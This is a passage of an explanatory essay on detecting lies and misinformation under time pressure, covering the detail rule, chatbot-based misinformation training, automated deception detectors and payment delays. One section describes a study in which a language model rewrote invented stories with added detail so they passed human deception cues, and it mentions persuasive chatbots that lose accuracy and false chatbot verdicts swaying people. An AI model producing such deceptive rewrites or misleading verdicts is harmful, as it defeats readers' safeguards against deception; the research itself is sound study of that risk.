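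No one seems to have published a test of the detail rule under a deadline. In one of Verschuere and colleagues' experiments, people took about a minute per statement. That is fast enough for security questioning, a use the researchers suggest, but slow for reading email.

The rule has a more serious problem with AI-written messages, because a language model can add details to any lie. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used a language model to rewrite invented personal stories so that they seemed truthful. In one story about a holiday cabin, the model added lush forests and a lake that "shimmered under the moonlight". When the model tailored its changes to human readers, the detail rule no longer helped them tell true stories from false ones.

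The rule could even make readers easier to mislead. A reader who takes detail as a sign of honesty would be inclined to trust the most persuasive chatbots, which make many factual claims and lose some accuracy as a result. Verschuere and colleagues tested the rule only on people's accounts of their own recent activities, and they say other cues may work better for fake news.

### Practising with a chatbot

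In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether having a chatbot explain why a story is false helps people spot the next one themselves. The study followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four news headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

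The chatbot improved accuracy by 21 percentage points on items people discussed with it. But their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed. In signal detection terms, people became less sensitive to the difference between real and fake items and more inclined to answer "true".

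This doesn't establish that the chatbot weakened their skills, because no group practised without it. Participants also judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired or bored. At the start of the last session, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper reports 1,512 judgements in each phase, although 67 people judging four items in three sessions would make only 804.

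The experiment provides evidence that people don't pick up the skill just by talking to a helpful AI. About a quarter of participants came to feel that the AI was helping them learn, but the group did not improve. Participants had little reason to practise, because the researchers had removed every item the AI got wrong. In the Czech experiment on AI-written text, by contrast, readers improved when they had to answer for themselves and then got feedback.

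How the chatbot helps may matter. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fake items afterwards. This is only a correlation, one of many the researchers examined, but it fits the idea that people learn more when they have to work out the answer.

Discussing a story took about nine turns of conversation, so a busy reader could do it only for the occasional important message. Asking the chatbot for a verdict would be faster, but the reader would depend on the chatbot being right. In Danry and colleagues' earlier experiment, false verdicts changed people's beliefs too.

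### Automated detectors

Deception-detection software can give a result in seconds, which makes it attractive to people in a hurry. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on software that classifies statements as honest or deceptive. The 3,653 models averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Careful manual methods are about as accurate, so the researchers propose a ceiling of 70–75% that current research practices are unlikely to raise. Large language models did no better than much simpler statistical methods.

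The detectors would probably do worse in everyday use. Researchers tested only about a quarter of them on independent data, where accuracy tended to be lower. The labels were often doubtful too, since only 12% of the studies used statements whose truth the researchers could verify.

Even 74.4% accuracy helps little when lies are rare. If a detector that is 74.4% accurate on both lies and truths checks 1,000 messages, 50 of them lies, it catches 37 lies but also flags 243 honest messages. Only 13% of its warnings are correct. That is better than the 6% for an average human judge, but an employee who had to investigate every warning would soon stop checking them.

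People also use lie detectors badly. In the experiment with a fictitious detector, Loconte and colleagues found that people's adjustments either reduced its accuracy or made no difference. They describe an earlier study in which software alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts. In another study, people who chose to see a detector's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown it automatically.

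Participants were more receptive to advice when judging whether a machine had written a text. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article was human-written, then saw estimates by GPT-4 or other students. They relied more on GPT-4 than on their peers, and their own estimates improved mainly when they followed good advice. Perhaps calling a text machine-written feels less serious than calling a person a liar, but it can still do harm. Fu and Hanaki cite cases in which detectors wrongly flagged students' work, leading to misconduct proceedings and delayed graduations.

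A deadline might make people more likely to accept a detector's result, as it did with automated face recognition. This would help if they had been wrongly overruling an accurate detector, but they would also accept more of its false alarms.

### Making people wait

If haste is the problem, software could slow people down. An email program could hold a suspicious link for 30 seconds, or a bank could delay an unusual payment until the next day. These are proposals, and the closest experimental evidence is mixed. Extra time seemed to help people judge news headlines, which they could compare with something they knew, but it didn't seem to help them judge strangers' faces or videos of possible liars.

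What people do while they wait probably matters too. In the alien medicine experiment, having to answer before seeing the AI's advice seemed to protect people in a hurry. A blank countdown wouldn't require any thought, and people might spend it reading another email.

A longer delay could help even if people get no better at spotting lies, because it gives them time to check. Someone whose bank holds a payment overnight has time to phone the supposed recipient or ask a relative.
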